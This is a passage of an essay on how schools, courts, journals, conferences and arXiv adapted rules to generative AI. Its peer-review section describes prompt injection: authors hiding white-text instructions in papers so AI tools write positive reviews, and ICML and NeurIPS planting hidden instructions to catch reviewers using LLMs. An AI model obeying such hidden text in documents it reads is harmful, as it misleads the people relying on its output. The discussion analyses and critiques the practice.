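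Most older codes also had broader clauses. Hingham's counted "unauthorized use of technology during an assessment" as cheating. A guide from Hochschule Stralsund (2026) explains a German university's examination regulations, which define deception as including "in particular" unauthorised aids and uncited passages from other texts. The guide treats unauthorised AI use as deception in the general sense, because the student misrepresents how independent the work is. A code whose plagiarism clause did not cover AI could therefore still forbid its use under another clause.

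But the word "unauthorised" does not make clear whether students may use a tool that no teacher has mentioned. Few teachers ever authorised spelling checkers or search engines, and students used them anyway. Somebody had to decide whether new tools were allowed by default.

### The Hingham history project

In autumn 2023, a Hingham student whom the court calls RNH was making a short documentary with a classmate about the basketball player Kareem Abdul-Jabbar for a history course. They pasted text from Grammarly, a writing tool that can generate prose, into their draft script and didn't mention AI. Two footnotes cited non-existent books, one by "Robert Lee" and one by "Jane Doe". RNH had spent about 52 minutes in the file, according to its revision history, while other students had spent seven to nine hours in theirs.

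The school gave RNH zero for two of the project's six parts and a Saturday detention, but let him start again on his own. His parents sued in September 2024, asking the court to remove the detention from his record and raise his course grade from C-plus to B before he applied to universities. They argued that the handbook did not expressly prohibit AI, and that an AI is not an "author" whose work anybody can steal.

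Levenson, a federal magistrate judge, turned down their request for a preliminary order that November. He saw no need to decide whether Grammarly was an author. He pointed out that students understand they may not copy *Beowulf* or the works of Homer and claim the credit, even though nobody is sure who composed them. The comparison is a little weak, since people did write *Beowulf*, and it existed before anyone copied it. The school had two other grounds, unfair advantage and unauthorised technology. Levenson also considered the assignment's purpose, which was to give students practice in research and writing and let the teacher assess their skills. He could see no teaching purpose in having a program generate the script.

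RNH had also received plenty of warning. His English teacher had given a lesson on AI, with a page of instructions telling students not to use it unless a teacher explicitly allowed it, and to credit it whenever they used it. He testified that he thought this applied only to English. But according to an administrator's notes from June 2024, before the lawsuit, he called it "an academic honesty point". His conduct therefore looks like a breach of a clear rule, even if the handbook's definition of plagiarism did not quite fit it.

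The parents emphasized the school's later decision to add AI to its handbook. Levenson found this mostly irrelevant, because the question was whether the old wording gave students enough warning. He also noted that the parents' lawyer had conceded that RNH never looked at the handbook's definitions while he was working, so RNH had not relied on a loophole in them.

The ruling is weaker evidence of what the handbook's words meant than its result suggests. It was preliminary, and the parents had to show that the school's behaviour would "shock the conscience", so the school could have won even with a rather poor reading of its own handbook. Levenson relied on older decisions that let schools punish misconduct without a rule specifically forbidding it. One of those decisions suggested that a severe penalty might need a specific rule, but a Saturday detention is not a severe penalty.

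### German courts and "outside help"

The Technical University of Munich (TUM) required applicants for a master's course to submit an essay of 1,500 to 2,000 words in English and declare that they had written it independently and "without outside help". In August 2023, it excluded one applicant. An AI detector had flagged 45% of his essay, but the university relied mainly on two experienced assessors, who found it far too polished for a recent graduate and very different from the essay he had submitted the year before.

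The applicant disputed the evidence, complaining that the assessors were in effect accusing him of writing too well. The court was not persuaded and refused to admit him provisionally. It reasoned that an examination is meant to establish a candidate's true performance and abilities, so a feigned performance cannot count. Gesetze Bayern (2024), the Bavarian legal database, records that the same court reached a similar result the next May over an essay that was only partly AI-written.

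The lawyers who summarise these rulings had reservations about the first one. Schlotfeldt and Brelle (2026), in *KI-Einsatz in Prüfungen*, object that it isn't clear which rules of good scientific practice govern AI, and that a weaker essay from an earlier year proves little because each exam shows only how a student performed on that occasion. Heckmann and Rachut (2024), in *Trust in Co-Creation*, call it a myth that the ruling brought legal certainty.

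A school case in Hamburg dealt more directly with the lack of a rule. A pupil handed in a reading log that he had made with ChatGPT, then got only a pass on the same subject in a supervised class test. He admitted using the program, and the school failed the log. *ChatGPT in der Schule* reports that his father objected that the school had no clear written rules on AI. Verwaltungsgericht Hamburg (2025), the city's administrative court, refused his application on December 15. The court reasoned that pupils have to do assessed work independently, so they need permission in advance for any aid that affects this independence.

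In February 2026, the administrative court in Kassel applied the same idea to two students, one with a bachelor's thesis in computer science and the other with a master's term paper. Both had signed a statement that they had received no unauthorised help. The court held that "outside help" can come from a person or a machine. It also distinguished a chatbot from Google, because a student who searches for sources still has to evaluate and use them, while a chatbot does that part too.

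These courts interpreted the old wording by its purpose and ruled that an aid that does part of the assessed work is banned until an examiner allows it. That reading should last because it doesn't name any particular program, but it leaves students to judge which aids count, which can be hard when a word processor can rewrite a paragraph. Acurio, a company that writes about the Kassel case, quotes the court as setting the threshold at "a single undeclared use of generative AI".

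This is worrying because the University of Kassel had failed both students and barred them from trying again, which ended their degrees. A student who loses a degree has a much stronger claim to a clearly written rule than one who gets a Saturday detention. The court allowed appeals because of the issue's fundamental importance.

### Missing rules and missing proof

O.P. Jindal Global University in India failed Kaustubh Shakkarwar, a master's student in law, after deciding that his answers in an online exam were AI-generated. He went to the Punjab and Haryana High Court in 2024. Free Press Journal's *Punjab, Haryana HC Issues Notice To Varsity On LLM Student's Plea* reports that he challenged the university to produce a specific rule against using AI in exams. According to BOOM, an Indian news site, he also said that he had written every answer himself, and that using AI isn't plagiarism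 anyway unless it infringes copyright.

The copyright argument is weak, because a student who copies from a book by Charles Darwin commits plagiarism without infringing anyone's copyright. The demand for a rule was a stronger argument, but the court never decided it. The university issued a new transcript passing the law student (Bar and Bench, *Punjab & Haryana High Court closes plea by law student*), and in November the court treated the remaining issues as moot (Pandit, 2024, *Punjab and Haryana High Court closes LLM student's plea against JGU*). The university may have feared losing on the rule or the evidence, or it may have had another reason for passing him.

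Students elsewhere have had more success disputing the evidence than pointing to a gap in the rules. In summer 2026, the Council of State, the highest Dutch court for education disputes, decided three AI cases at once. It ruled that universities must prove AI fraud "beyond reasonable doubt", according to Erasmus Magazine's *AI in thesis is not always fraud, rules highest education court*.

A marketing student at the University of Groningen won his case against the university on August 12, according to OOG Groningen's *AI maakt zooitje van scriptie RUG-student* (2026). His thesis bibliography listed works that do not exist. He said he had asked ChatGPT to reorganise the list after finishing it, and he produced an earlier version without the errors. The university pointed to three references in the main text that were missing from the bibliography and concluded that AI had invented those too.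 The judge searched online and found all three. He ruled that the student had been careless, which justified a lower mark but not punishment. The case did not address whether the student was allowed to use ChatGPT for this task.

A master's programme in Rotterdam required students to declare their AI use, including their prompts and what they had used from the answers. One student submitted no declaration for one assignment and an incomplete one for another, and AI had compiled both bibliographies. She lost her case. A student in Maastricht denied using AI and blamed the errors in her assignments on a poor internet connection, incomplete notes and dyslexia. She also lost, because the errors didn't appear in the notes she gave the court.

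The Rotterdam student and RNH had both been given instructions they didn't follow, and this counted against them. None of these courts excused a student just because a code failed to mention AI. *AI in scriptie is niet altijd fraude, oordeelt hoogste onderwijsrechter* (Linthorst, 2026) suggests that the demand for strong proof may explain why so few AI cases have reached the Dutch courts. A Dubai court has upheld a student's dismissal over an AI-written thesis with invented references (Ali, 2026, *AI controversy costs Dubai student his place in master’s programme*), and a University of Michigan student has sued over what she calls wrongful discipline (Reason, 2026, *U Michigan Student Sues Alleging Wrongful Discipline for Unauthorized AI Use*).

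Another Dutch case shows that judges can still take the word "plagiarism" literally. A student at Tilburg had summarised sources in his own words but put quotation marks around the summaries. The university called this plagiarism, and the Council of State asked what he had taken from somebody else. Linthorst's *Student eist 20 duizend euro van Tilburg University* (2026) reports that he is now claiming €20,000 for almost a year's delay. A university that charged a ChatGPT user with plagiarism would have trouble answering the same question, which is a good reason to charge deception instead.

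### From Reading's invented students to the theses of 2026

Court cases involve only students whom somebody suspected, so Peter Scarfe and colleagues at the University of Reading tested how often examiners would miss AI-written answers. They published the experiment in 2024 as *A real-world test of artificial intelligence infiltration of a university examinations system*. They enrolled 33 invented students in five psychology modules covering all three years of the degree. The exams were unsupervised and taken at home, and some required short answers while others required essays. The researchers submitted unedited answers from GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. The markers didn't know about the experiment.

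Markers failed to flag 94% of the AI scripts. On average, the AI scripts scored about half a grade boundary higher than the real students' work. The researchers calculated that, across the modules, a set of AI scripts had an 83.4% chance of outscoring a random set of the same number of real ones. The real students scored higher only in a final-year module, and the researchers suggested that its more abstract questions were harder for GPT-4.

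The experiment covered one subject at one university, and some of the real students may have used AI too, which would have narrowed the gap. The result is also dated, because the invented students' answers came from a model that is now several generations old. A real student who cheated could have improved the model's answers by editing them.

A Dutch investigation in October 2026 suggests that real students also submit work written by AI. The broadcaster RTL found that a chatbot had written most of the text in one in five recent university master's theses, according to a passage quoted in GeenStijl's *Studenten schrijven scriptie met AI*. Most of the students said they had read all their sources, but three out of four bibliographies listed articles that don't exist, which the students couldn't explain. Any such figure for authorship is an estimate, and it depends on the wording. EenVandaag's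 *Grote groep studenten gebruikt AI voor scriptie* (2026) describes the finding as one in five students using AI while writing a thesis, which would include students who only used it to check spelling. The education minister called the practice fraud and wanted universities to intervene.

A class's overall marks can reveal a problem that no single script shows. At Brown University, one class averaged 96 on an assessment, with 40 perfect scores, after earlier midterm averages of between 65 and 80. Stauffer (2026), in *College Professor's Clever AI Trap Uncovers Rampant Cheating*, takes this as evidence of widespread AI cheating. It is hard to attribute so large a jump to a more diligent class, but the scores don't show which of the 40 students earned their marks.

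### Telling students and changing the task

Many universities responded to chatbots by writing better instructions. Some used a traffic-light system for assignments, with red for no AI, amber for some and green for unrestricted use. The Australian researchers Thomas Corbin, Phillip Dawson and Danny Liu argue in *Talk is cheap* (2025) that such instructions change little.

They divide changes to assessment into two kinds. A discursive change alters only what students are told, while a structural change alters how they have to do the task. A red light on a take-home essay is discursive, because a student working alone can ignore it without the teacher being able to tell. Moving part of the writing into a supervised class, or having students discuss their drafts with a tutor, is structural. The mark then depends much less on whether students chose to follow the instructions.

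One way to apply the argument is to ask whether a student who ignored every instruction on the sheet would still get a mark that shows what they can do. If so, the change is structural. Asking for personal reflections, as the Australian game contest did, fails this test.

Written instructions were decisive in the Rotterdam court case and important in the Hingham one. They also help honest students, who otherwise have to guess what their teacher will tolerate. But Corbin and his colleagues are mainly concerned with what a mark proves, and a university can have an enforceable rule yet rarely catch the students who break it. The Rotterdam student was caught because her bibliography listed books that don't exist. If the chatbot had listed real ones, her missing declaration might have gone unnoticed.

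In several of the cases, the evidence came from watching students work or hearing them explain work they had submitted. The Hamburg pupil's class test made his reading log look suspicious. The Kassel court treated a gap between a student's written work and spoken account of it as a sign of AI use. In a mathematics case from North Rhine-Westphalia, which Schlotfeldt and Brelle also summarise, a pupil couldn't explain her answers a week later or enter the degree sign, which the problems required, on her calculator. The schools and universities made these structural checks too late, after they had begun to suspect somebody.

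### Secure and open assessment

The University of Sydney, where Liu works, has built its assessment system around this distinction. Since 2025 it has been sorting assessments into two types, secure and open. Secure assessments, which include written exams, practical tests and oral exams, are supervised, and students may not use AI in them unless the teacher allows it. Open assessments are everything else, such as essays and projects that students do in their own time. Students may use AI in these, and teachers advise them how to use it well.

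Sydney reasons that a ban nobody can enforce rewards the students who break it, which is also the problem Codeforces has. Under the new system, every student may use AI on an essay but must later show, in a supervised room and without AI, that they have learned the material.

Combining secure exams with open work, in which students may use AI, has drawbacks. A two-hour exam is a poor test of planning, patience and the ability to change one's mind, all of which a research essay tests. Students may also let AI do all their open work and discover in the exam how little they practised. If open work still counts towards a degree, some of the final mark measures how well a student uses AI, which employers may or may not want to know. The university can reduce these problems by having secure assessments cover whatever a graduate must be able to do alone, but it can't remove them without supervising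 all assessed work.

### The end of remote exams

Exams taken at home under a webcam were also supposed to be supervised. The organisers assumed that software or a remote supervisor could detect which tools a candidate was using. This was always doubtful, because a laptop camera shows little of the desk in front of it. The limited view mattered far more once a candidate could photograph a question with a hidden phone and get a good answer within seconds.

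The Association of Chartered Certified Accountants (ACCA), a professional body with students worldwide, introduced remote exams during the Covid-19 pandemic. In December 2025 it announced that it would end them from March 2026, except in exceptional circumstances. Its chief executive, Helen Brand, said that systems for cheating were advancing faster than the safeguards against them.

The LSAT, the main admission test for American law schools, has made the same change. The Law School Admission Council announced in 2025 that most candidates would have to go to a test centre from August 2026. AI was only part of the reason, and perhaps not the main part. The council cited security in general. It had been especially concerned about organised cheating and theft of questions, and had already decided to stop online testing in mainland China. Staff at a test centre can also stop people from filming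 the questions.

Test centres don't prevent all cheating. In the North Rhine-Westphalian case, nobody caught the pupil using a forbidden aid in her written exam, but the court concluded that she had used one, such as AI, partly because a chatbot given a photograph of the question produced a strikingly similar solution.

### The cost of supervision

The return to exam centres is hardest on candidates who live far from one. An accountancy student on a remote island may need a flight, a hotel and two days off work to sit a three-hour exam, and a poorer candidate may have to give up. Remote exams had removed most of these costs.

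As well as costing them money, taking an exam at a test centre can deprive disabled candidates of things they may have at home, such as a suitable chair, their own screen reader, a nearby bathroom and the option of lying down during a break. A centre can provide some of this, but usually only after the candidate has disclosed a condition and sent in medical evidence. Candidates whose illness varies from day to day can't know months ahead whether they will be well enough on the date they book.

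ACCA and the law school council both allow exceptions to in-person testing. The LSAT remains available at home to candidates with a medical need or extreme difficulty in reaching a centre. Critics can object that an exception makes disabled people prove something nobody else has to, and may lead others to suspect their results. Cheats also have a reason to seek an exception. An organiser could reduce that risk by sending a supervisor to the candidate's home or by following a remote exam with a short oral one. Either would cost far less for a few hundred people than for everybody.

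Remote supervision was also difficult for some disabled candidates. Software that monitors for suspicious movement can flag a person who has tics or looks away from the screen to think. Honest candidates, including disabled ones, also suffer if employers stop trusting the qualification. This is a good reason to supervise the exams that decide whether somebody qualifies, but a much weaker reason to make a student travel to sit a practice test.

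## Journal rules on authorship and peer review

Journal editors want findings that readers can rely on and someone who will answer for them if they turn out to be wrong. Unlike examiners, they rarely need to know whether an author could have done the work alone. In late 2022 and early 2023, a few papers appeared with a chatbot listed as an author, and editors had to decide whether a chatbot could take responsibility for the findings.

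Nature's *ChatGPT listed as author on research papers* (2023) cites four papers that credited ChatGPT as an author. *Nurse Education in Practice* published an article by "O'Connor, S. & ChatGPT", and *Oncoscience* published one that named ChatGPT first and a human second. The other two were preprints, which are papers posted online before peer review. An editor told Nature's news team that one of the credits was a mistake. According to The Scholarly Kitchen's *Academic Publishers Are Missing the Point on ChatGPT* (2023), at least some of the others seem to have been experiments on the limits of authorship, much as Boris Eldagsen's picture was an experiment on photography awards.

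### Four criteria for authorship

Many medical journals follow the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), which had a test for authorship years before ChatGPT. Under ICMJE's *Recommendations for the Conduct, Reporting, Editing, and Publication of Scholarly Work* (2017), an author had to meet all four of these criteria:

- Making a substantial contribution to the idea or design of the study, or to collecting, analysing or interpreting its data.
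- Drafting the paper, or revising it critically for important intellectual content.
- Giving final approval to the published version.
- Agreeing to be accountable for the whole work, which includes making sure that somebody looks into any question about its accuracy or integrity.

ChatGPT arguably meets the first criterion. If a researcher asks it for hypotheses and tests one, or gives it a dataset to analyse, its contribution would count towards authorship if it came from a colleague. This was a weak argument in 2023, but OpenAI's agents did more for the Navier–Stokes proof than many human co-authors do for their papers. The second criterion is easier to meet, since a chatbot can draft a whole paper.

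The case for listing a chatbot as an author fails on the approval requirement. A chatbot will write "approved" if asked, but the person using it decides whether to ask and can keep asking until the answer suits. The accountability requirement is even harder to meet. Suppose a reader notices a year later that the figures in a table don't add up. The editor needs someone who can open the laboratory records, explain the discrepancy and face consequences if the explanation is bad. A chatbot has no reputation or job to lose, and its maker may have withdrawn the model by then.

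The accountability criterion survived because it doesn't concern how well anyone writes or reasons. A better model can meet the first two criteria more fully, but it is no easier to hold responsible. The committee had also stated the purpose of the criteria, which is to reserve authorship for people who "deserve credit and can take responsibility for the work". This is close to a *purpose clause*, wording that states what a rule is for and tells whoever applies it to judge accordingly. The committee therefore didn't have to change its test. ICMJE's *Defining the Role of Authors and Contributors* now adds that chatbots should not be authors because they can't be responsible for a paper's accuracy, integrity and originality.

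The criteria are less effective at ensuring that human authors contributed much. A person who types a research question into a chatbot has some claim to the idea. The 2017 text required an author who hadn't drafted the paper to have revised it critically, but the current text only requires "reviewing", so somebody who reads an AI draft closely and changes nothing could qualify. The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading AI conference, openly accepts that a human author may have done little. Even if an LLM produces an entire piece of research, ICLR requires a human author "for accountability".

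### Science's ban and the rules that replaced it

In January 2023 the *Science* journals went beyond refusing to list AI as an author and announced what Chemistry World describes as a complete ban on text-generating programs. Their editor-in-chief, Holden Thorp, told *Nature*'s reporter, Stokel-Walker (2023), that using AI-generated text without proper citation could count as plagiarism. *Nature* chose a milder rule that month. Its editor-in-chief, Magdalena Skipper, wanted authors to document their use of LLMs in the methods or acknowledgements, where appropriate (quoted in Mind Matters, 2023).

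*Science* later adopted much the same position. An unsigned fact sheet, Balospe's *Journal-policy landscape on AI authorship*, dates the change to November 2023. *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge* (He and Bu, 2025) reports that by the end of 2025 *Science* allowed authors to use AI for writing assistance if they declared it clearly.

| | AI as an author | AI help with writing | Dates |
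|---|---|---|---|
| *Science* | No | Allowed with a clear declaration | Ban in January 2023, apparently loosened that November |
| *Nature* | No | Allowed if documented in the paper | January 2023 |
| ICMJE | No | Allowed if described in the cover letter and the paper | First guidance in 2023, latest revision in January 2026 |

The wording still differs in places. *Top 100 Publishers' Author Guidelines on Generative Artificial Intelligence* quotes *Nature*'s publisher as stating that LLMs "do not currently satisfy our authorship criteria", and the word "currently" leaves room for the policy to change. The ICMJE has instead become stricter. In January 2026 it added a section on AI to its recommendations (ICMJE 2026). *Use of AI by Authors* warns that failing to disclose AI use may amount to misconduct in some circumstances. The ICMJE also tells authors not to cite AI-generated material as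 a primary source, so they can't really use Thorp's remedy for plagiarism, a proper citation, and have to describe what the program did.

### How many authors disclose

To test whether journals' AI policies work, He and Bu collected the policies of 5,114 journals in January 2025, all from the top quarter of a standard citation ranking. Of these journals, 3,556 required disclosure of AI use, 27 banned AI and two allowed it without disclosure. They found no policy for the other 1,529.

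They then estimated how much AI-generated text appeared in the abstracts of 5.2 million papers published between January 2021 and June 2025. Their statistical method produces estimates for large groups of papers, not for individual ones. AI text increased sharply from 2023, about as fast in journals with a policy as in journals without one.

Checking for disclosure required full texts, which were available for 75,172 papers from 2023 onwards. Only 76 of them, about 0.1%, disclosed using AI to help with the writing. The disclosure rate rose from 0.01% at the start of 2023 to 0.43% in the first quarter of 2025, when the estimated share of AI content was roughly 17%, about 40 times as high.

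Some of this gap may have an innocent explanation. He and Bu counted disclosures in the methods and acknowledgements sections, so they would have missed an author who told the editor in a cover letter. Their method can't separate a paper that AI wrote from one whose grammar it corrected, and some authors may not think that grammar corrections need to be disclosed. Many policies were also new, and papers take months to appear. But I doubt that these reasons explain a factor of 40.

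Authors seem no more likely to disclose AI use where a journal requires it, though the numbers are small. Two-thirds of the 76 papers that disclosed it came from journals with an AI policy, and about 70% of all the journals had one.

Authors have little reason to disclose their use of AI, since disclosure gains them nothing and may make a reviewer suspicious, and they are unlikely to get caught if they keep quiet. ICMJE's *Editors' Role in Ensuring Responsible Use of AI* warns editors that authors may not admit to using AI even when asked. ICLR threatened to reject papers that made extensive use of LLMs without disclosing it (ICLR), but most of the authors it caught had, like the student in Rotterdam, cited work that doesn't exist. Software compared the references with databases, at least three people looked at each paper it flagged, and the organisers rejected every paper with a confirmed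 fabricated reference (ICLR).

### Confidentiality rules and chatbots

Peer reviewers see unpublished work, so journals have long required them to keep it secret. The 2017 ICMJE text called manuscripts the authors' "private, confidential property". It barred reviewers from discussing them publicly, taking ideas from them or keeping copies. The Council of Science Editors' *Reviewer Roles and Responsibilities* tells reviewers not to share material with "anyone outside the review process" without approval. These rules guard against other people, such as a rival who hears about a result and publishes it first.

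Even if a chatbot isn't "anyone", a reviewer who pastes a manuscript into one sends the text to a company's servers, and the company may keep it or train a model on it. Buckmaster suspected this kind of use of his private prompts in the dispute over Navier–Stokes. The ICMJE has kept its old sentences and added, in *Responsibilities in the Submission and Peer-Review Process*, that confidentiality may prohibit uploading a manuscript to AI software "where confidentiality cannot be assured". It also requires reviewers to ask the journal's permission before using AI. ICLR likewise applied its Code of Ethics' general duty to protect confidentiality.

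This extension of the old rule is sound, but it only deals with leaks. A reviewer who runs a model on a private computer can have it write the entire review without leaking anything. Another reviewer might upload a paper to a public chatbot just to have an unfamiliar theorem explained, then judge the paper with great care. Only the second reviewer breaches confidentiality, but most authors would probably prefer that reviewer.

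Journals differ on whether reviewers may use AI. Lin (2025), in *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review*, reports that 46% of the top 100 medical journals prohibited AI in peer review, 32% allowed limited use and 22% gave no guidance. Even so, more than half of about 1,600 academics surveyed in 111 countries had used AI while reviewing (Briefly's *More than half of researchers now use AI for peer review*).

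### AI-written reviews at ICLR

ICLR publishes its reviews, so anyone can check all of them for AI text. In November 2025 Graham Neubig of Carnegie Mellon University, suspicious of some wordy feedback on his own papers, offered a reward to anyone who would scan the 2026 conference's reviews. Slashdot's *Major AI Conference Flooded With Peer Reviews Written Fully By AI* (2025) reports that Pangram, whose detector later flagged the Caine Prize story, replied the next day.

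Pangram screened about 75,800 ICLR reviews with a model that sorts text into five classes, from fully human to fully AI-generated. The model put 15,899 of them, or 21%, in the last class and found some AI involvement in more than half. As a check, the company ran the same model on ICLR reviews from 2022, before ChatGPT. The model classed none of those as fully AI-generated, according to *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated* (Emi, 2025).

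The control is good evidence that the model seldom mistakes ordinary human prose for a chatbot's. But Pangram sells detectors, and reviews from 2022 can't show how well the model distinguishes a review written by AI from one heavily rewritten by AI. The distinction matters because ICLR allowed reviewers to improve their wording with an LLM if they disclosed it. A reviewer who read the paper, made rough notes in Korean and had a chatbot turn them into English might well be among the 21%.

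Emi thinks reviewers were letting AI judge papers as well as write the reviews, because reviews with more AI text gave higher scores. If AI had only rephrased people's opinions, he argues, the average scores would have been the same. That follows only if reviewers who use AI are otherwise similar to those who don't. Reviewers in a hurry, for example, may be both more likely to use AI and more generous.

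A fully AI-written review did not automatically break ICLR's rules. The organisers named two possible violations, false content and a breach of confidentiality. A reviewer who generated an accurate review on a private system and disclosed it would seem to have committed neither. If the purpose of peer review is to get an expert's opinion, that reviewer would have followed the letter of the rules without serving that purpose.

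ICLR's organisers ran two detectors of their own and told the area chairs, the senior researchers who oversee groups of papers, which reviews both had flagged as entirely AI-generated. The area chairs treated this as one sign of a poor review, much as they would if a review were unusually short. Reviewers whom the area chairs repeatedly flagged for low quality will lose their place in the pool, but the organisers didn't punish AI use as such.

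### Instructions hidden in papers

Some authors found a way to exploit reviewers' reliance on AI. In July 2025 Nikkei Asia's *'Positive review only'* (2025) reported that 17 preprints from 14 institutions in eight countries contained instructions to AI tools, hidden in white text or tiny letters that a person would overlook but a program would read. Lin searched again and counted 18. Most of the instructions were simply to praise the paper or recommend accepting it. Three listed the strengths a review should emphasise and the trivial weaknesses it could admit. Authors can remove such text before they post a paper, so there were probably more.

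One author, whose paper a conference had rejected for "scientific misconduct", anonymously defended the paper's hidden text in Philosophy News' *LLM Usage and Manipulation in Peer Review*, arguing that it had not explicitly violated the conference's policies and did nothing unless a reviewer broke the rules first, like hot sauce in a packed lunch that a colleague keeps stealing. A professor at Waseda University in Tokyo called such text a counter to "lazy reviewers" (Smithsonian Magazine's *Some Researchers Are Hiding Secret Messages in Their Papers*).

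The first half of this defence has some force, because an author can fairly complain about being penalised for something no rule mentioned. The second half is weak. Hot sauce punishes and exposes the thief, but an instruction to praise the paper gets the author a good review without doing either to the lazy reviewer. Lin points out that a real trap would contain something neutral or absurd, such as an order to review a different paper. The anonymous author admitted that, in hindsight, such a prompt would have been better.

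Conferences classed the practice under offences they already recognised. The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) called it scientific misconduct and compared it to offering a bribe, which is wrong even though reviewers aren't supposed to take bribes (ICML's *Publication Ethics*). ICLR classed it as collusion, or attempted collusion if it failed, because the author was asking for a favourable review. Both applied existing prohibitions according to their purpose, as the German courts did with "outside help". ICML was lenient at first. When it found a handful of cases among papers already accepted for 2025, the conference was about a week away, so it reported the authors to its board and let the papers stand.

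### Two reviewing policies at ICML

For 2026, ICML let people choose between two rules on using LLMs in peer review. Of the 74 past reviewers who had answered the organisers' second survey, about 40% strongly preferred a ban and about 30% strongly preferred permission, according to *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for LLMs in reviews* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2025). Around half said that as authors they would insist on reviewers who didn't use LLMs.

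Policy A prohibited LLMs at every stage, except for accidental use through tools such as search engines and spelling checkers. Policy B allowed reviewers to use LLMs to understand difficult concepts, look for related work and polish their reviews, and to upload a paper if the system would not train on it. They could not ask for a summary, a list of strengths and weaknesses, or the review itself (ICML). Authors could require Policy A for their papers, but any who were also reviewers then had to be willing to follow it themselves. No reviewer who strongly preferred Policy B had to follow Policy A.

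To detect LLM use, ICML then put hidden text in every submitted PDF, instructing any LLM to include two particular phrases in the review. It drew the phrases at random for each paper from a list of 170,000, so a reviewer who didn't use an LLM was extremely unlikely to include both by chance. A person checked every match. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) puts the probability of wrongly flagging even one review under Policy A at 0.0001.

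The trap caught 795 reviews, about 1% of the total, written by 506 reviewers. All of them had agreed not to use LLMs, so they had broken a clear rule. ICML deleted those reviews. It also removed 51 reviewers from the pool because more than half of their reviews had triggered the trap, and deleted the rest of their reviews. The heaviest penalty was rejection of a paper. Each paper had to have one of its authors nominated as a reviewer, and if that reviewer had broken Policy A, ICML rejected the paper. It rejected 497 papers for this reason, about 2% of all submissions.

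The penalized reviewers' co-authors lost a paper because of someone else's violation. ICML had warned that a reviewer who broke the rules could lose every submission, and the penalty gives co-authors a reason to nominate someone reliable. But it is blunt, because a reviewer who studied a paper closely and then had a chatbot polish the review faced the same penalty as one who never opened the file, even though Policy B allowed such polishing.

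The 1% is a minimum and isn't comparable with the 21% at ICLR. Most models followed the hidden text more than 80% of the time in tests, but the method was public for nearly the whole review period, and a reviewer who knew about it could easily avoid it. It mainly caught reviewers who uploaded the file and pasted back the answer. The organisers conceded that they couldn't realistically enforce some of Policy B's limits, such as the one on which LLM a reviewer could use.

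NeurIPS, another large AI conference, planted similar text in its papers in 2026 to enforce a ban on uploading them to chatbots. Nihar Shah, who led the effort at ICML, says researchers there gave it "overwhelming support". Sören Auer, a computer scientist in Hannover who reviewed for NeurIPS, objected that the practice treated reviewers as suspects. The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference's use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026) reports that Auer converted a paper to a Word document, saw the hidden text and rejected the paper, assuming its authors had added the text. He withdrew the rejection after finding hidden text in a second paper.

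## Limits on preprints and grant applications

Preprint servers and research funders both need people to read submissions. Until recently, neither had much need for a rule on how many one researcher could send, because the effort of writing them already limited the number. Someone who spends three weeks on each grant proposal can write at most about 17 a year, even if they do no research.

It also made researchers choose between their ideas, since few people will spend three weeks on a 2% chance of a grant. If a language model cuts the three weeks to an afternoon, the same long shot becomes a sensible bet, and a researcher can make twenty of them. Each proposal may still follow the funder's rules, which never limited the total because nobody could send that many. (Employers and courts have the same trouble with job applications and filings.)

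### How arXiv came to set a limit

arXiv is the world's largest preprint server. Volunteer moderators check each submission for originality and scholarly interest before it appears, though they don't referee it. Authors may use AI if they disclose it and take responsibility for the result.

In autumn 2025 arXiv began requiring evidence that two kinds of computer science paper had already passed peer review: review articles, which survey other people's research, and position papers, which argue for a view. Neither kind needs an experiment or a proof, so a chatbot can produce one from start to finish, and arXiv was receiving hundreds of review articles a month. The Decoder notes that the requirement wasn't technically a new rule, because arXiv had never officially accepted either kind. Moderators had let some through at their discretion, which was workable when writing a survey still meant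 reading the papers in it.

arXiv took two more steps in 2026, according to Gault (2026) of the technology site 404 Media. From January, new authors needed an endorsement from somebody who already posted on arXiv. Previously, an academic email address had been enough. In May, arXiv said it would ban people for a year if they submitted AI slop.

On October 1 arXiv introduced a cap of two submissions per person per calendar month, in every subject. In the announcement, *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, Boboris (2026) explained that before AI there had been "an easily discernible, practical limit" to how fast anyone could produce independent papers. Moderators had relied on this unstated limit and only needed to restrain the few people who far exceeded it. Boboris called the new policy a stopgap while arXiv improves its tools and works out what to expect of authors who use AI.

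The details follow from what arXiv is short of, which is moderators' time:

- A rejected paper uses up one of the two places, because somebody had to read it. A paper that its author withdraws before it appears does not.
- The cap counts only the person who submits a paper, not the co-authors.
- A paper that moderators hold past the end of the month doesn't count against the next month.
- Revised versions of an existing paper have a separate, looser limit.

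闻乐 (2026) reports in the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI that a person may also have no more than three submissions in progress at once, a limit that dates from 2024.

arXiv's other reason is fairness. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs its editorial advisory council, said in a statement that a fairly small proportion of authors were sending many low-quality papers and taking up a disproportionate share of moderators' time, which could delay good papers by days or weeks. arXiv complained of "thin papers of narrow scope", and of "salami" papers, which slice one study into several articles. Many of these fail its existing standards, so the flood isn't made up only of papers that follow the rules. But a moderator has to read a paper to find that out.

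### Why the total still rose

arXiv received 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. That is growth of roughly 10% a year for eight years and then 40% a year for two. The artificial intelligence category grew more than sixfold in those last two years. In October, the first month of the cap, submissions reached a record 42,152, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026).

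A cap restricts only the people who would have exceeded it. Suppose a small server has 20 prolific submitters and 500 occasional ones, and that 100 more occasional ones turn up in the month when it introduces a limit of two:

| | Month before the cap | First month of the cap |
|---|---|---|
| Prolific submitters | 20 people × 6 papers = 120 | 20 people × 2 papers = 40 |
| Occasional submitters | 500 people × 1 paper = 500 | 600 people × 1 paper = 600 |
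| Total | 620 | 640 |

The cap removed 80 papers, as intended, but the total still went up. Without the cap, the total would have been 720.

One month is too little to show whether arXiv's cap failed, though October's record isn't very encouraging. Submissions rose by 4.4% from September, whereas the trend of the previous two years would have given just under 3%. October is a day longer, so the rise per day was only about 1%, but the extra day was a Saturday, when people presumably submit less. The more important number for arXiv is how many papers the heaviest submitters sent before and after the cap, since they were taking up the moderators' time.

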